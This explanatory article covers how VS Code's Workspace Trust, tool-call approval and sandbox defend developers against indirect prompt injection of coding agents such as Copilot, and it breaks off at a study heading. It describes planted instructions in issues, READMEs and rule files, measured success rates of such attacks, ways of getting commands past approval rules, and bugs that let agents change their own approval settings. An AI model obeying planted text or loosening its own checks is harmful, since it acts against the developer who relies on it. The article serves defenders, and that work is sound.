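# Workspace Trust and tool-call approval as defenses for coding agents

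## How files in a repository can redirect a coding agent, and where the user can stop it

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is a Microsoft code editor in which programmers open a project's folder, edit its files and run commands in a built-in terminal. The folder is often a repository, which contains a project's files and the history of their changes, and it often comes from GitHub, a website where anyone can publish code and download other people's. GitHub also makes Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside the editor. Copilot originally suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. In agent mode, the developer types a goal, such as repairing a failing test, and a language model searches the project, edits files, runs the test and tries again if it still fails.

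A coding agent acts with the developer's own access to the machine, and it reads a lot of text that the developer did not write. Its language model can mistake a sentence in that text for a request from the user. VS Code has two controls that can keep such a mistake from doing damage. Workspace Trust is a setting that determines whether code and configuration in a given folder may run. Tool-call approval is the decision to let the agent take one particular action.

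### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program on its own. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds the results back to the model.

A tool is a kind of action the model can request, such as reading a file, changing one, searching the project or running a terminal command. The model's request to use a tool is a tool call. In one of Kasper's examples, the call is a single line of structured text that names the terminal tool and gives the command "npm test", which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The harness checks the line, starts the command and captures its output.

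Some tools come with the editor, and others from extensions or MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. GitHub runs one that lets an agent read issues, which are posts that report bugs or request features. The server that VS Code uses to introduce MCP servers lets an agent open web pages in a browser and take screenshots of them.

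With these parts in place, a turn runs as follows, according to VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses*:

1. The developer sends a request. The harness adds its own standing instructions, context such as project files and earlier messages, and the definitions of the available tools, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model returns an answer or a tool call.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness applies the permission rules, which may mean asking the user, and then runs the call and captures the result.
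4. The result joins the conversation, which goes back to the model.
5. The model chooses again: another tool call, a question for the user, or a final answer.

One request can trigger many passes through this loop, which Kasper calls rounds. The harness rebuilds the whole prompt for every round and includes the tool results so far. A paragraph that the agent read in the second round can therefore still be in the prompt in the tenth, so a harmful action may come several rounds after the agent reads the file that prompted it. Between rounds, the harness checks whether the user has cancelled.

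VS Code can also run other harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which have their own permission settings. An older harness, labelled Local, will be removed in February 2027, and some available descriptions of approval prompts apply only to it.

### Why the model can confuse a document with an instruction

When VS Code sends a conversation to the model, it sends each message with a label, with separate labels for the harness's instructions, the user's question and the output of tools. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the service behind Copilot blends these labelled messages into a single text before the model processes them. The developer's question and a stranger's bug report therefore become part of the same sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

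A language model predicts each token from a single sequence that contains both its instructions and any outside text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older problem that engineers solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a careless site passes them to its database as part of a query. Sending the query and the visitor's input separately prevents this, because the database then never executes the input. A language model has no separate slot for input. Developers can mark outside text as data and train models to give the user's instructions priority, and both measures make a model less likely to follow planted text, but David C doubts that anything will prevent prompt injection completely.

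In an indirect prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who never uses the recruiter's software but hides a line in a CV telling it to approve the CV for interview.

Manipulating a recruiter's scoring tool produces a bad score, but a coding agent can run commands. David C's comparison with a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into acting for them, therefore fits a coding agent better. He advises assuming that such manipulation will sometimes succeed and limiting what the system around the model can do, preferably with safeguards that do not themselves depend on a language model. Workspace Trust is such a safeguard, and so is tool-call approval when a person gives it.

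### An issue that asks for something else

Suppose a developer maintains a small calendar program and trusted its folder long ago. A stranger opens an issue to report that the program shows the wrong weekday in leap years. At the bottom the stranger has added a sentence asking any AI assistant that reads the issue to post a comment saying that the maintainers have confirmed the bug. The developer asks Copilot for a summary of the issue. (GitHub's security tests in 2025 used the same arrangement, with far less friendly requests in the issue.)

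Before typing her request, she could have stopped the agent from posting a comment by switching off the tool that posts comments, which a summary does not require. VS Code's *Understand tools in AI agents* explains that the model can choose only from enabled tools. Adding "and don't change anything" to her request would have been a weaker defense because, according to VS Code's *Understand AI agents*, such wording guides the model but does not change its tools or permissions.

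The issue is not yet in the model's context, so the model returns a tool call to fetch it. The editor may ask the developer to approve the call. She rightly approves it, since she wanted the issue fetched. But the result contains the hostile sentence, which the approval prompt could not have shown her before the text was fetched.

In principle, a person could read the result before the model does. For web pages, the old Local harness allows this by asking for one approval to contact a site and another to add its content to the conversation. Copilot's built-in web fetch has no second prompt, according to VS Code's security guidance, so the page goes to the model once the developer allows the address.

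The model may now treat the stranger's sentence as part of the bug report and write the summary, or it may treat the sentence as an instruction and return a second tool call, this time to post a comment. Copilot's default setting is Manual permissions, under which any action that is not auto-approved waits for the user's confirmation, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The confirmation prompt shows the tool and its inputs, so a developer who reads it can see that the agent is trying to post a comment when she asked for a summary. She can then decline the call or stop the agent.

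Tool-call approval protects the user only if a prompt appears. A prompt might not appear if a saved choice or rule already covers the call. In 2025, GitHub's tester also found several sensitive actions that ran without confirmation, and the VS Code team then fixed them.

Her last chance comes when she reviews what the agent did. This works well enough for edited files, since she can inspect the changes and restore an earlier version. But restoring files does not reverse a completed command or network request, as VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains, and the comment would already be on GitHub under her name.

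A subtler instruction would have passed all of these points. If the stranger had asked the assistant to describe the bug as trivial, the model could have done so in its summary without another tool call. The developer would have had nothing further to approve and would have found out only by reading the issue.

### Two sources of hostile text

The calendar developer was right to trust her own folder, since the hostile text came from outside it. But when a developer downloads an unfamiliar project, the person who wrote the files may be the attacker.

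Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, draw this line for GitHub. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory file, and visitors' agents read it. Anyone with an account can write an issue, and the maintainers' own agents read that. The two defenses in VS Code line up with the distinction:

| Who wrote the text | How it reaches the agent | Workspace Trust | Approval |
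|---|---|---|---|
| The repository's own author | README, source code, configuration and other files in the folder | Faces it first: agents do not run until the user trusts the folder | Faces it only once the user has trusted the folder |
| Strangers, writing to a project the user trusts | Issues, pull requests, web pages, results from MCP servers | Does not help: the folder is already trusted | Faces it alone, one tool call at a time |

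Workspace Trust lets the user decide whether to trust a whole folder before work starts. By default, a new folder opens in Restricted Mode, where, according to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*, the user can read and edit files but agents do not run. No Copilot agent in that window will therefore act on a poisoned README. Tool-call approval lets the user decide on a single action during the work. When trusting a folder, the user may know who wrote it but cannot know what an agent will later do with its contents. An approval prompt shows the exact command, though the user may not know which file led the model to request it. The sandbox is a third layer, a set of operating-system limits on which files and network addresses a process can reach, whether or not anyone approved the action.

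The two sources are harder to separate in practice than in the table. An attacker can get a change accepted into an honest project or take over a maintainer's account, and the attacker's files then appear to come from the project's author. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes these two routes in its experiments. Developers can also bring in hostile text themselves. Many download rule files, which are standing instructions for how an agent should write code for a project, and *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats these shared files as a separate route. If a developer adds a stranger's rule file to a folder that is already trusted, tool-call approval is the only one of the two defenses that still applies.

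Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. They also found four in some two million READMEs, which is a higher rate, but four cases are too few to support a firm comparison. They did not count attacks in visible text. More than half of the 43 were aimed at agents that sort issues, review code or run automated workflows for a project, so the usual target was not an editor with a developer using it. One attack, from July 2026, was meant to make the agent of Google's Gemini CLI project expose an access token, and it was hidden in a bug report that would have looked ordinary to a maintainer reading the page.

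### What the agents did in 2025 when nobody had to approve

Even rare attacks can be effective. The best-known early measurement comes from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a testing program called AIShellJack against Copilot in VS Code and against Cursor, a rival editor built on VS Code. They wrote 314 hostile instructions, based on a public library of security tests, and planted them in coding rule files. Then they gave the agent the ordinary job of tidying up the code according to the rules and logged the commands it ran.

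Auto-approval was on in both editors, and VS Code's list of forbidden terminal commands was empty, so the results measure how often the agents obeyed planted text when no person had to approve their actions, not whether approval works. On one TypeScript project, Copilot ran commands that matched the hostile instruction in 52.2% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4 and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cursor's rates on the same project ranged from 69% to 83%, and its highest rate on any of the five projects was 84.1%. Liu and colleagues ran each test once and counted an attack as successful even if the command did not finish its work, though their manual check found that about nine in ten of the counted successes did finish.

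Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study, so its percentages are out of date. But in 2026, Zhu and colleagues found that poisoned repositories still succeeded against a newer agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, in 8.6% to 45.5% of runs, depending on the task.

Two smaller experiments in the 2025 study matter more for the user than the headline rates. In a trial with 20 of the attacks on Cursor, the wording of the developer's request made little difference. Five versions, some with a different task, each led to between 15 and 19 successes. The attacker's wording mattered far more, and one rephrasing reduced the successes to zero.

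In the other experiment, Liu and colleagues changed the planted text to tell the agent to write the hostile commands into one of the project's source files instead of running them in the terminal. The file contained the commands in 277 of 314 runs. An approval prompt for terminal commands does not cover that file once the developer runs the program herself, as she does many times a day.

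## Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar repository

Suppose the developer of the calendar program finds a library on GitHub that converts dates between the Gregorian and Hebrew calendars. She knows nothing about its author. She wants Copilot to connect the library to her program, so she downloads the repository and opens its folder in VS Code. If she follows VS Code's security guidance, she proceeds in this order:

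1. She leaves the folder in Restricted Mode, where it opens by default, and reads the files. A banner and a badge in the status bar show that the folder is restricted.
2. She inspects the configuration that can start programs:
   - Tasks, in `.vscode/tasks.json`, are saved commands for jobs such as building the project.
   - Hooks are commands that run at fixed points in an agent's session, such as before each tool call. They can sit in `.claude/settings.json`, a file that VS Code shares with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026).
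   - MCP servers appear in `.vscode/mcp.json` or `.mcp.json`, along with the commands that start them.
   - Workspace settings, also in the `.vscode` folder, can contain the path of a program for the editor to run. She does not have to know which settings are risky, because the Workspace Trust editor links to a list of those that Restricted Mode is holding back.
3. She trusts the folder if she finds nothing unexpected and is satisfied with its author. Otherwise she leaves it restricted.

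### What Restricted Mode turns off

An editor for programmers runs many programs on the user's behalf, and a project's own files often determine which ones. VS Code's documentation gives these reasons for the restrictions:

| Feature | How a hostile folder could use it | In Restricted Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Any file may enter the model's context and carry an injected instruction | Off |
| Terminal | A shell may run start-up scripts or load variables from files in the folder | VS Code asks for trust before opening one |
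| Tasks | The repository's author writes the commands, and everyone who downloads the project gets them | VS Code asks for trust before running or even listing them |
| Debugging | Starting a debug session can run a program | VS Code asks for trust first |
| Workspace settings | A setting can point to a malicious program in place of, say, a linter, which checks code for errors | VS Code ignores the risky settings |
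| Extensions | Most run code, and some run whatever program a setting specifies | Off or limited, unless the extension's developer has declared that it is safe here |

Restricted folders block the terminal by default because opening one can run code from files in the folder. Some developers configure their shells to prevent this, and version 1.109 added a setting that lets them use terminals in restricted folders. Extensions can also keep some features. The built-in PHP extension, for example, still works in a restricted folder but ignores a setting that could point it at a malicious program.

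Restricted Mode disables agents entirely, both in the editor and in the separate Agents window, where developers manage several agent sessions at once. The developer therefore cannot ask Copilot whether the date library is safe, even though she downloaded it for Copilot to work on. Restricted Mode protects her only until she wants the agent's help, because she then has to trust the whole folder, which also enables its debugging configuration, its settings and her remaining extensions.

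### How far trust extends

VS Code keeps a list of trusted folders, and trusting a folder also trusts all its subfolders. VS Code's documentation describes using this to sort projects into two parent folders, "TrustedRepos" and "ForEvaluation".

The developer adds TrustedRepos to her list of trusted folders and keeps her calendar program there, so it opens with every feature on. She downloads the date library into ForEvaluation, which is not on the list, so it opens in Restricted Mode. If the library passes her inspection, she trusts only the library's folder, and the other projects in ForEvaluation stay restricted. She no longer has to answer the trust question for each of her own projects, so she may think more carefully when asked about a stranger's.

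With this layout, choosing where to save a download is a security decision. If she saves the library in TrustedRepos out of habit, or inside the calendar program's folder because she means to use it there, VS Code trusts it without asking. She also can't open both projects in one window and restrict only the library. If she adds an untrusted folder to a trusted window, VS Code asks whether to trust it, and if she declines, the entire window switches to Restricted Mode.

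Until June 2026, the Workspace Trust editor also made it easy to trust a parent folder by mistake, because its "Trust Parent" button looked just like the "Trust" button next to it. The team removed the button in version 1.126 for this reason, according to the release notes of Visual Studio Code (2026). Users can still trust a parent folder by adding its path to the list.

Some environments are trusted automatically, including GitHub Codespaces, which are development machines that GitHub hosts, and running Docker containers that the user attaches to the editor. The documentation's reason is that users should already have a high level of trust in these managed environments. However, the repository on a trusted machine may still come from a stranger. Working on a remote machine protects the developer's laptop but not her GitHub account. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Orca found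 that configuration files in a repository could run commands in a Codespace without the user's approval, and that an attacker could use them to steal a GitHub token that can read and write on the victim's behalf.

MCP servers that a repository configures also inherit the folder's trust. Once the developer trusts the date library, any server in its configuration can start without a separate prompt, so she has to inspect the library before trusting it.

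Restricted Mode cannot contain a malicious extension, because the extension can run its own code and ignore the restrictions. An extension that isn't malicious can also mishandle a restricted folder. In July 2025, Microsoft's *Python extension for Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) disclosed such a flaw. The developers fixed it by disabling the extension in untrusted folders.

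### The fake job interviews

Attackers can exploit the trust decision without an AI agent. *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Jamf had been following. The attackers asked developers to download a repository, often as a technical assignment for a job. In January 2026, when the article was published, VS Code showed users a large dialog when they opened a new folder, asking whether they trusted whoever wrote its files. If the victim said yes, VS Code processed the repository's task file, which could immediately run the attackers' commands. On Macs, these commands started a backdoor that let the attackers run more code even after the victim closed the editor. Researchers have attributed the campaign, known as Contagious Interview, to a group working for North Korea.

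A candidate who believes she is dealing with an employer will probably say she trusts the authors. She also has to open the project if she wants the job.

Jamf's report drew about 300 comments on Hacker News, where Daniel Imms of the VS Code team defended the design. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks*, Imms argued that Workspace Trust was the protection against this attack and that the victims had dismissed a clear warning. He said turning off automatic tasks would not protect someone who trusts a malicious folder, because autocomplete, test runners and agents can also run code from it.

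Critics replied that many people click through the dialog without understanding it. One had used VS Code for years but could not define Restricted Mode. Another complained that the warning that VS Code "may automatically execute files in this folder" read like boilerplate. A researcher wanted a specific warning when a folder contained a tasks file. Imms answered that "may" was accurate because the editor cannot know what installed extensions will do with a folder. The team had considered adding more detail to the dialog but decided it would be too much.

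Imms was right that tasks were one route among several. But his defense of the word "may" also supports the critics. If the editor cannot tell what a folder will run, it shows the same warning for harmless and hostile projects, so the warning doesn't help the user tell them apart. The dialog also appeared before she could look at the files.

VS Code has since changed both defaults. Imms had said the team planned to stop running tasks automatically in version 1.109, and the release notes confirm that it did so on February 4, 2026. Tasks in a trusted folder now start when the folder opens only if the user has changed that setting.

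The other change came on June 24, when version 1.126 began opening all new folders in Restricted Mode by default, with a banner in place of the dialog. Some commenters had proposed this, but five months earlier Imms had written that he "highly doubt[ed]" it would ever happen, because it would add confusion and change the experience of using the editor too much. He preferred to do it only for places such as temporary folders. In its summary of the June and early July releases, GitHub (2026) described the change as a way to browse new folders safely first and trust them when ready. Users can restore the old dialog in the settings.

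According to VS Code's account from July 2021, an early design opened folders quietly in Restricted Mode and delayed asking whether the user trusted them for as long as possible, but the team released the trust dialog instead. According to Zed's announcement, Zed, another code editor, opens new projects in a restricted mode. In that mode, it does not apply the project's settings or start the language servers and MCP servers they configure.

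Users had to answer the old dialog before they could begin, but under the new default they stay protected if they ignore the question. This should help people who open a folder only to read a log or change one line, a case that commenters had raised with Imms. It helps a job candidate less, because her assignment probably requires her to run the project, and VS Code will prompt her to trust it as soon as she opens a terminal or starts the debugger. If she uses a terminal outside the editor, Workspace Trust does not apply. Xhaflaire therefore also advises developers to vet a JavaScript project before running "npm install", which downloads its dependencies and can execute install scripts.

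### Flaws in the enforcement

Browsing in Restricted Mode is safe only if the editor applies the restrictions correctly, and reports in 2026 described three flaws in how VS Code separated trusted folders from untrusted ones.

The first vulnerability, CVE-2026-21518, became public on February 10. VS Code did not always require trust before starting MCP servers, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Microsoft GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21518* (2026) lists all versions before 1.109.2 as affected.

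On the same day, Visual Studio Code's *Terminal auto replies restriction* (2026) disclosed a problem with a setting that answers terminal programs automatically. The setting could run commands repeatedly in a trusted folder and could stay active when the user opened another folder in the same window. Version 1.109.1 fixed this by marking the setting as restricted.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-69278, came to light on August 11, seven weeks after Restricted Mode became the default. According to Microsoft, content in an untrusted folder could run code before the user granted trust. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69278* (2026) lists 1.132.1 as the first unaffected version.

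The procedure also includes updating the editor because of these flaws. A developer with an old version could have followed every other step for the date library and still run its code by opening the repository.

### What a judgment about authors can cover

The date library will keep changing after the developer decides to trust it. When she downloads an update next month, the new files will go into a folder she has already trusted, and if they include a new MCP server, it can start without a separate prompt. VS Code's guidance is to review changes other people make to this configuration, which in practice means checking the same few files after each update.

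The code that a project downloads can also change after someone has inspected it. Jamf's team saw the web address in the malicious repository change several times, once after the hosting company had taken down the attackers' code. The attackers could also have replaced the code at an address without changing the repository. A command that downloads and runs code should therefore count against a project even if the download looks harmless when inspected.

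Inspecting a folder won't reveal text that strangers write elsewhere, like the bug report in the calendar example. Even within the folder, the inspection covers only part of what an agent reads, because it is designed to find configuration that starts programs, and an injected instruction can be ordinary prose. Imms himself wrote in January that a malicious repository could now consist of a prompt injection "hidden in a markdown file", the plain-text format of most READMEs. To rule that out, the developer would have to read every file that the agent might read, which is hardly practical for a large project.

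*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, reports that Copilot Chat added the names of files in the open folder to its prompt, and that the model sometimes followed instructions contained in those names. Microsoft replied in October 2025 that this was consistent with the intended design of Workspace Trust and was not a security vulnerability, and it did not plan a fix.

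There is a good argument for relying on Workspace Trust instead of cleaning up file names. No agent runs in Restricted Mode, so no file name reaches a model. An attacker who can add a file to a repository can also put the instruction inside the file, so cleaning up file names would close only one of many routes. A file name that reads like a command is also easier to notice than a sentence deep in the source code.

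Workspace Trust prevents this attack only by keeping the agent off. Anyone who uses Copilot in a folder has already trusted that folder, so Workspace Trust doesn't protect anyone the attack could affect. Even a user who was right to trust a project's author is at risk, because a stranger can contribute a malicious file long afterward. Microsoft's reply is a fair reason not to treat file names as a separate flaw, but developers are still at risk.

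In a trusted folder, the developer still had the approval prompt as a defense. Tenable noted that some actions in its demonstration required the user's approval, but that a user in agent mode may approve actions quickly without fully understanding them.

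## Deciding which actions the agent may take without asking

The calendar developer has inspected the date library, trusted its folder and asked Copilot to connect the library to her program. Her approval settings now determine which of the agent's tool calls run immediately and which wait for her approval. She uses the Copilot harness, the default for new sessions. According to Microsoft's *Choose an agent harness*, the older Local harness, which Microsoft is retiring, doesn't enforce some of the sandbox and permission rules that the Copilot harness enforces.

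### One command under Manual permissions

Suppose the agent has edited a few files and wants to build the program with the command "npm run build". Under Manual permissions, the call goes through these steps:

1. The Copilot runtime, the software that carries out tool calls for several Copilot products, can approve a command immediately if it only reads data or will run in the sandbox. A build writes files, and the developer has not turned on the sandbox, so the call continues to the next check.
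2. VS Code looks for a rule or saved approval that covers the command. If it finds one, the command runs.
3. Otherwise, a prompt shows her the command. She can select Allow Once or Skip, or open a menu of broader approvals.
4. If she allows the command, it runs. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* points out that a shell command can do anything the user's account can, including deleting files and pushing code.

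Many calls never reach the third step, so "Manual" is a slightly misleading name.

Users can't correct a command in the approval prompt. If a command is nearly right, they have to skip it and tell the agent what to change, according to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*. With the May releases, GitHub (2026) added an experimental feature that may help users judge terminal commands by showing an AI-generated risk level and a short safety explanation. VS Code's security guidance still advises users to check the command, paths, addresses and accounts for themselves instead of relying on the agent's explanation. This is sensible because a model following a planted instruction can also describe a harmful command as routine.

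### Assisted permissions and Allow all

The developer can choose a permission level for each session. GitHub (2026) introduced the first levels in March and called them Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. The current levels are Manual permissions, Assisted permissions and Allow all.

Under Assisted permissions, a language model assesses the risk of every tool call. Calls it considers low-risk run without a prompt. If it considers a call riskier, or can't determine the risk, the developer decides. Microsoft made this level generally available on October 28, 2026, according to the release notes reprinted in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

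A model can detect what a fixed rule misses, such as a familiar command with an unusual argument. But if the model wrongly approves a dangerous call, the developer never sees a prompt for it. VS Code warns her about such mistakes when she first selects Assisted permissions. This level also doesn't meet David C's preference for safeguards that don't depend on a language model. Measuring how often such reviewers make mistakes requires experiments.

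The Allow all permission level runs every tool call without confirmation. Autopilot, which is an agent mode and not a permission level, does the same. It also retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise stop the agent, so the agent can keep working until it judges the task complete.

A developer's choice of where the agent works can also turn off approval prompts. In the Agents window, she can have it work in a Git worktree, a separate set of the project's files. Worktree sessions always use Allow all, according to VS Code's approval guide. The worktree keeps the agent's edits separate from hers, but it does not limit which commands the agent can run or which services it can reach.

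A separate setting, global auto-approval, removes the prompts in every project. In Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the VS Code team reported that people were turning it on without thinking hard enough about the consequences. Some wrongly believed they needed it to auto-approve terminal commands. The team added what it called a "deservedly scary-looking warning" and renamed the setting without carrying over existing choices, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again.

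### What a saved approval covers later

Under Manual permissions, the developer will soon tire of approving the same build command. The menu in the prompt lets her save an approval, and the options depend on the kind of action:

| What she approves | What the approval covers | What could later run without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| An exact command | That command only | The same command after somebody has changed the script it starts |
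| A command prefix, such as "npm run build" | The prefix with any further arguments | A build with arguments she has never seen |
| A website | One host, such as example.com, but not its subdomains | A request to any page on that host, including pages that strangers wrote |
| A file | Reading or editing that file, with a separate approval for each | Another read or edit of the file, for whatever reason |
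| A folder | The whole Git repository that contains the file, or the file's parent folder if there is no repository | A read or edit of a file that has nothing to do with the one in the prompt |

Even if a developer approves only an exact command, what that command does can change later. For example, "npm run build" runs build steps that npm reads from a file in the project. If the agent or a contributor changes that file, the earlier approval still covers the command.

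Approving a website has two risks. The agent can include data in a URL it requests, which discloses that data to whoever runs the site. The page that comes back can also contain planted instructions. Approving a large site where anyone can post is therefore riskier than approving a software library's own documentation site.

She also chooses how long the approval lasts. "Allow Once" covers one call. An approval "in this Session" remains after she closes the window and can still apply when she resumes the session days later. "Always Allow" covers future sessions on the same Agent Host, the background process that runs her agents, even after a restart. For terminal commands and websites on her own machine, it also adds the approval to her user settings. An approval she gives while working on the calendar can therefore cover a call in a project she downloads a year later.

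VS Code has commands to review and clear saved approvals. A remote session keeps its own approvals, so changes a developer makes on her laptop don't affect what she approved on a remote machine.

A user can also mark a tool as ineligible for auto-approval, which should make it always require manual approval. However, according to VS Code's security guidance, organizations can't assume that such a policy makes a person confirm each call in a Copilot session.

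### Rules for terminal commands

The agent uses one tool for all terminal commands, and approving that tool outright would allow every command. VS Code therefore evaluates each command separately. Its built-in rules let common read-only commands run and require approval for risky ones, such as those that delete files. Users can add their own rules. Suppose the developer has these four:

```
"mkdir": true
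"git status": true
"del": false
"/dangerous/": false
```

The first two auto-approve creating a folder and showing which files have changed. The third requires approval for deleting files with `del`. The slashes in the fourth mark a pattern that matches any command containing the word "dangerous".

VS Code splits a compound command into its parts. The whole line runs without a prompt only if every part matches a true rule and no part matches a false one:

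| Command | How the rules apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir build; git status` | Both parts match true rules | Runs |
| `mkdir build; del old.txt` | The second part matches a false rule | Prompt |
| `node convert.js` | No rule matches | Prompt |
| `mkdir dangerous-dates` | Matches a true rule and a false one; the false rule wins | Prompt |

A rule set to false also overrides an approval the user saved for the session. But it only requires a prompt, where the user can still allow the command. To block a command outright, the user needs something else, such as a hook that rejects the call before it runs.

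A false rule doesn't always trigger a prompt, because the runtime can approve read-only and sandboxed commands before VS Code checks the rules. If the developer turns on the sandbox, `mkdir build; del old.txt` may run without a prompt despite her rule about `del`. She also can't rely on a false rule to make the agent ask before it prints a confidential file, because printing a file is read-only.

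VS Code's approval guide calls terminal auto-approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". To apply the rules, VS Code has to work out from a command's text what the shell will do, and it can get this wrong. Its parsers for PowerShell and bash may miss commands in a line. It parses zsh and fish commands as if they were bash, despite differences in syntax. An attacker can also disguise a command so that it doesn't match any rule that requires approval.

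Better parsing would solve only part of the problem, because even a perfect parse of "npm run build" does not show what the build will do. VS Code's rules are good at sparing the developer prompts for harmless commands from a well-behaved agent, but they are much less reliable when somebody is trying to get a harmful command past them.

### Edits that take effect before the review

When the agent edits files, the developer can look at each change and choose Keep or Undo. Although this looks like an approval prompt, the agent may already have saved the change to disk, because it often has to change several files in steps. GitHub noted in its 2025 security assessment that "keep" therefore did nothing.

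For most source code the delay does little harm, since she can undo a bad change before running the code. But VS Code or another program may reload a configuration file as soon as it changes. If the new configuration starts a program, that program can run before she can undo the edit.

Since version 1.104, released in September 2025, the agent has had to ask before editing sensitive files. By default these are files in common system folders, files outside the open project, and dotfiles, which have names that begin with a dot and often hold configuration. Users can add other file patterns.

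This confirmation covers edits that the agent makes with its editing tools. It doesn't stop the agent from reading a sensitive file, and it doesn't guarantee a prompt when a terminal command changes one. Auto-approval modes can bypass the confirmation. A separate, experimental check tries to detect terminal commands that write to files. By default, it requires approval only for writes outside the project, and it can miss some of those.

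The later review can also miss changes made through the terminal, because the list of edits where the developer chooses Keep or Undo leaves out files that a command changed. VS Code's guidance is to inspect all changed and new files before committing, including those not on the list.

### What the sandbox restricts

The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits when a process tries to open a file or connect to an address, so an unusual command spelling that would get past a terminal rule doesn't help an attacker get past the sandbox. The sandbox works with every permission level. Under Allow all, commands run without prompts but stay inside the sandbox.

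The sandbox is still a preview feature on macOS and Linux, and experimental on Windows. GitHub (2026) announced the preview of local sandboxing for Copilot in June and said the release focused on isolating shell commands. In VS Code's Copilot sessions, the sandbox covers shell commands and any processes they start, and it can be configured to cover MCP servers and language servers. It does not cover the agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages, which have their own permission checks.

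GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* lists the default sandbox rules for Copilot CLI, the version of Copilot for the terminal. Commands can write to the current folder, temporary folders, the repository's Git data and some caches. They can read certain system and developer-tool folders, but not the user's whole home folder. The sandbox blocks access to the local network.

The current Copilot sandbox leaves outbound internet access open. The first experimental version in VS Code, released in February 2026, blocked all network access by default, according to Visual Studio Code's release notes. Open access lets an agent download packages, but it also lets a sandboxed command send whatever it can read to an outside server. Since the runtime can approve sandboxed commands without a prompt, turning on the sandbox could remove the developer's chance to stop such a command. To prevent the command from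 reaching the internet, she has to restrict the network separately.

Copilot CLI partly protects Git and GitHub credentials. Sandboxed commands receive placeholders, and a local proxy substitutes the real credentials only for requests to approved addresses. A command therefore can't simply read the GitHub token and send it elsewhere, but it may still be able to use the token on GitHub itself, for example to push code.

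If the sandbox blocks a command, Copilot CLI can ask the user for permission to rerun it outside the sandbox. If the user agrees, the command runs without the sandbox's protections and may receive real secret values. VS Code's advice for blocked commands is to grant access to the particular path or site the command needs, which keeps the other limits in place.

### How the checks have failed

In several bypasses that researchers have reported since 2025, a check depended on a file that the agent could change. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) describes one in which the agent could edit the setting that governed its own approvals. The flaw became public on August 12, 2025, and Microsoft patched it the same day. GitHub's assessment that year found that edits to other configuration could also take effect before the user reviewed them. The VS Code team responded by restricting edits outside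 the project and requiring confirmation for sensitive files. In a November 2025 post that Intruder reproduces, a researcher reported bypassing the patch for CVE-2025-53773 and said that Microsoft had fixed the new flaw as CVE-2025-64660.

GitHub's tester found that the fetch tool compared web addresses with a pattern instead of parsing them, so it could treat an attacker's site as trusted. The team stopped the tool from using the list of trusted sites and made it ask before contacting any new address. The tester also found that a browser tool meant for testing local sites could open outside ones without any check, and the team added a prompt there too.

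Official records describe three more bypasses in 2026, but only briefly:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-41109* (2026), published on May 12, attributes a bypass to the mishandling of special characters or commands in output passed to another component. Version 1.119.1 fixed it.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-45482* (2026), published on June 9, concerns path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the folder that a check is meant to enforce. Version 1.123.2 fixed it.
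- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65675* (2026), published on August 11, covers a bypass in the Copilot Chat extension and gives no type of weakness. Version 1.132.1 is the first unaffected one.

None of these records identifies the security feature an attacker could bypass, so they don't show that approval prompts failed. The first two, though, fit the pattern of software misinterpreting text or a path.

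Most of the repairs for the 2025 flaws added a prompt, and some of those prompts depend on further matching. For example, VS Code asks before a sensitive edit only if it recognizes the file's path as sensitive. A stronger repair is to keep the approval rules out of the project. On the developer's own machine, the Copilot harness now takes its rules for terminal commands and websites from her user settings, not the project's. An agent that edits the date library's settings file can't give itself new permissions that way, even if the developer never notices the edit.

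## Whether people catch dangerous actions, and what could replace the prompts

In March 2026 a magazine editor asked Copilot to fetch a Microsoft blog post, draft a 700-word article, find a code repository and check the word count with PowerShell commands. He used Default Approvals, the forerunner of Manual permissions. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot (Preview) for AI Prompts*, the agent stopped for his approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another, including each time it recounted the words.

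This was a writing job, so a programming task might need more or fewer prompts. But a developer who has clicked Allow on a dozen harmless commands has little reason to read the next prompt closely. This decline in attention over many similar prompts is called approval fatigue. Approval protects the developer only if she still reads the prompt for a dangerous command.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

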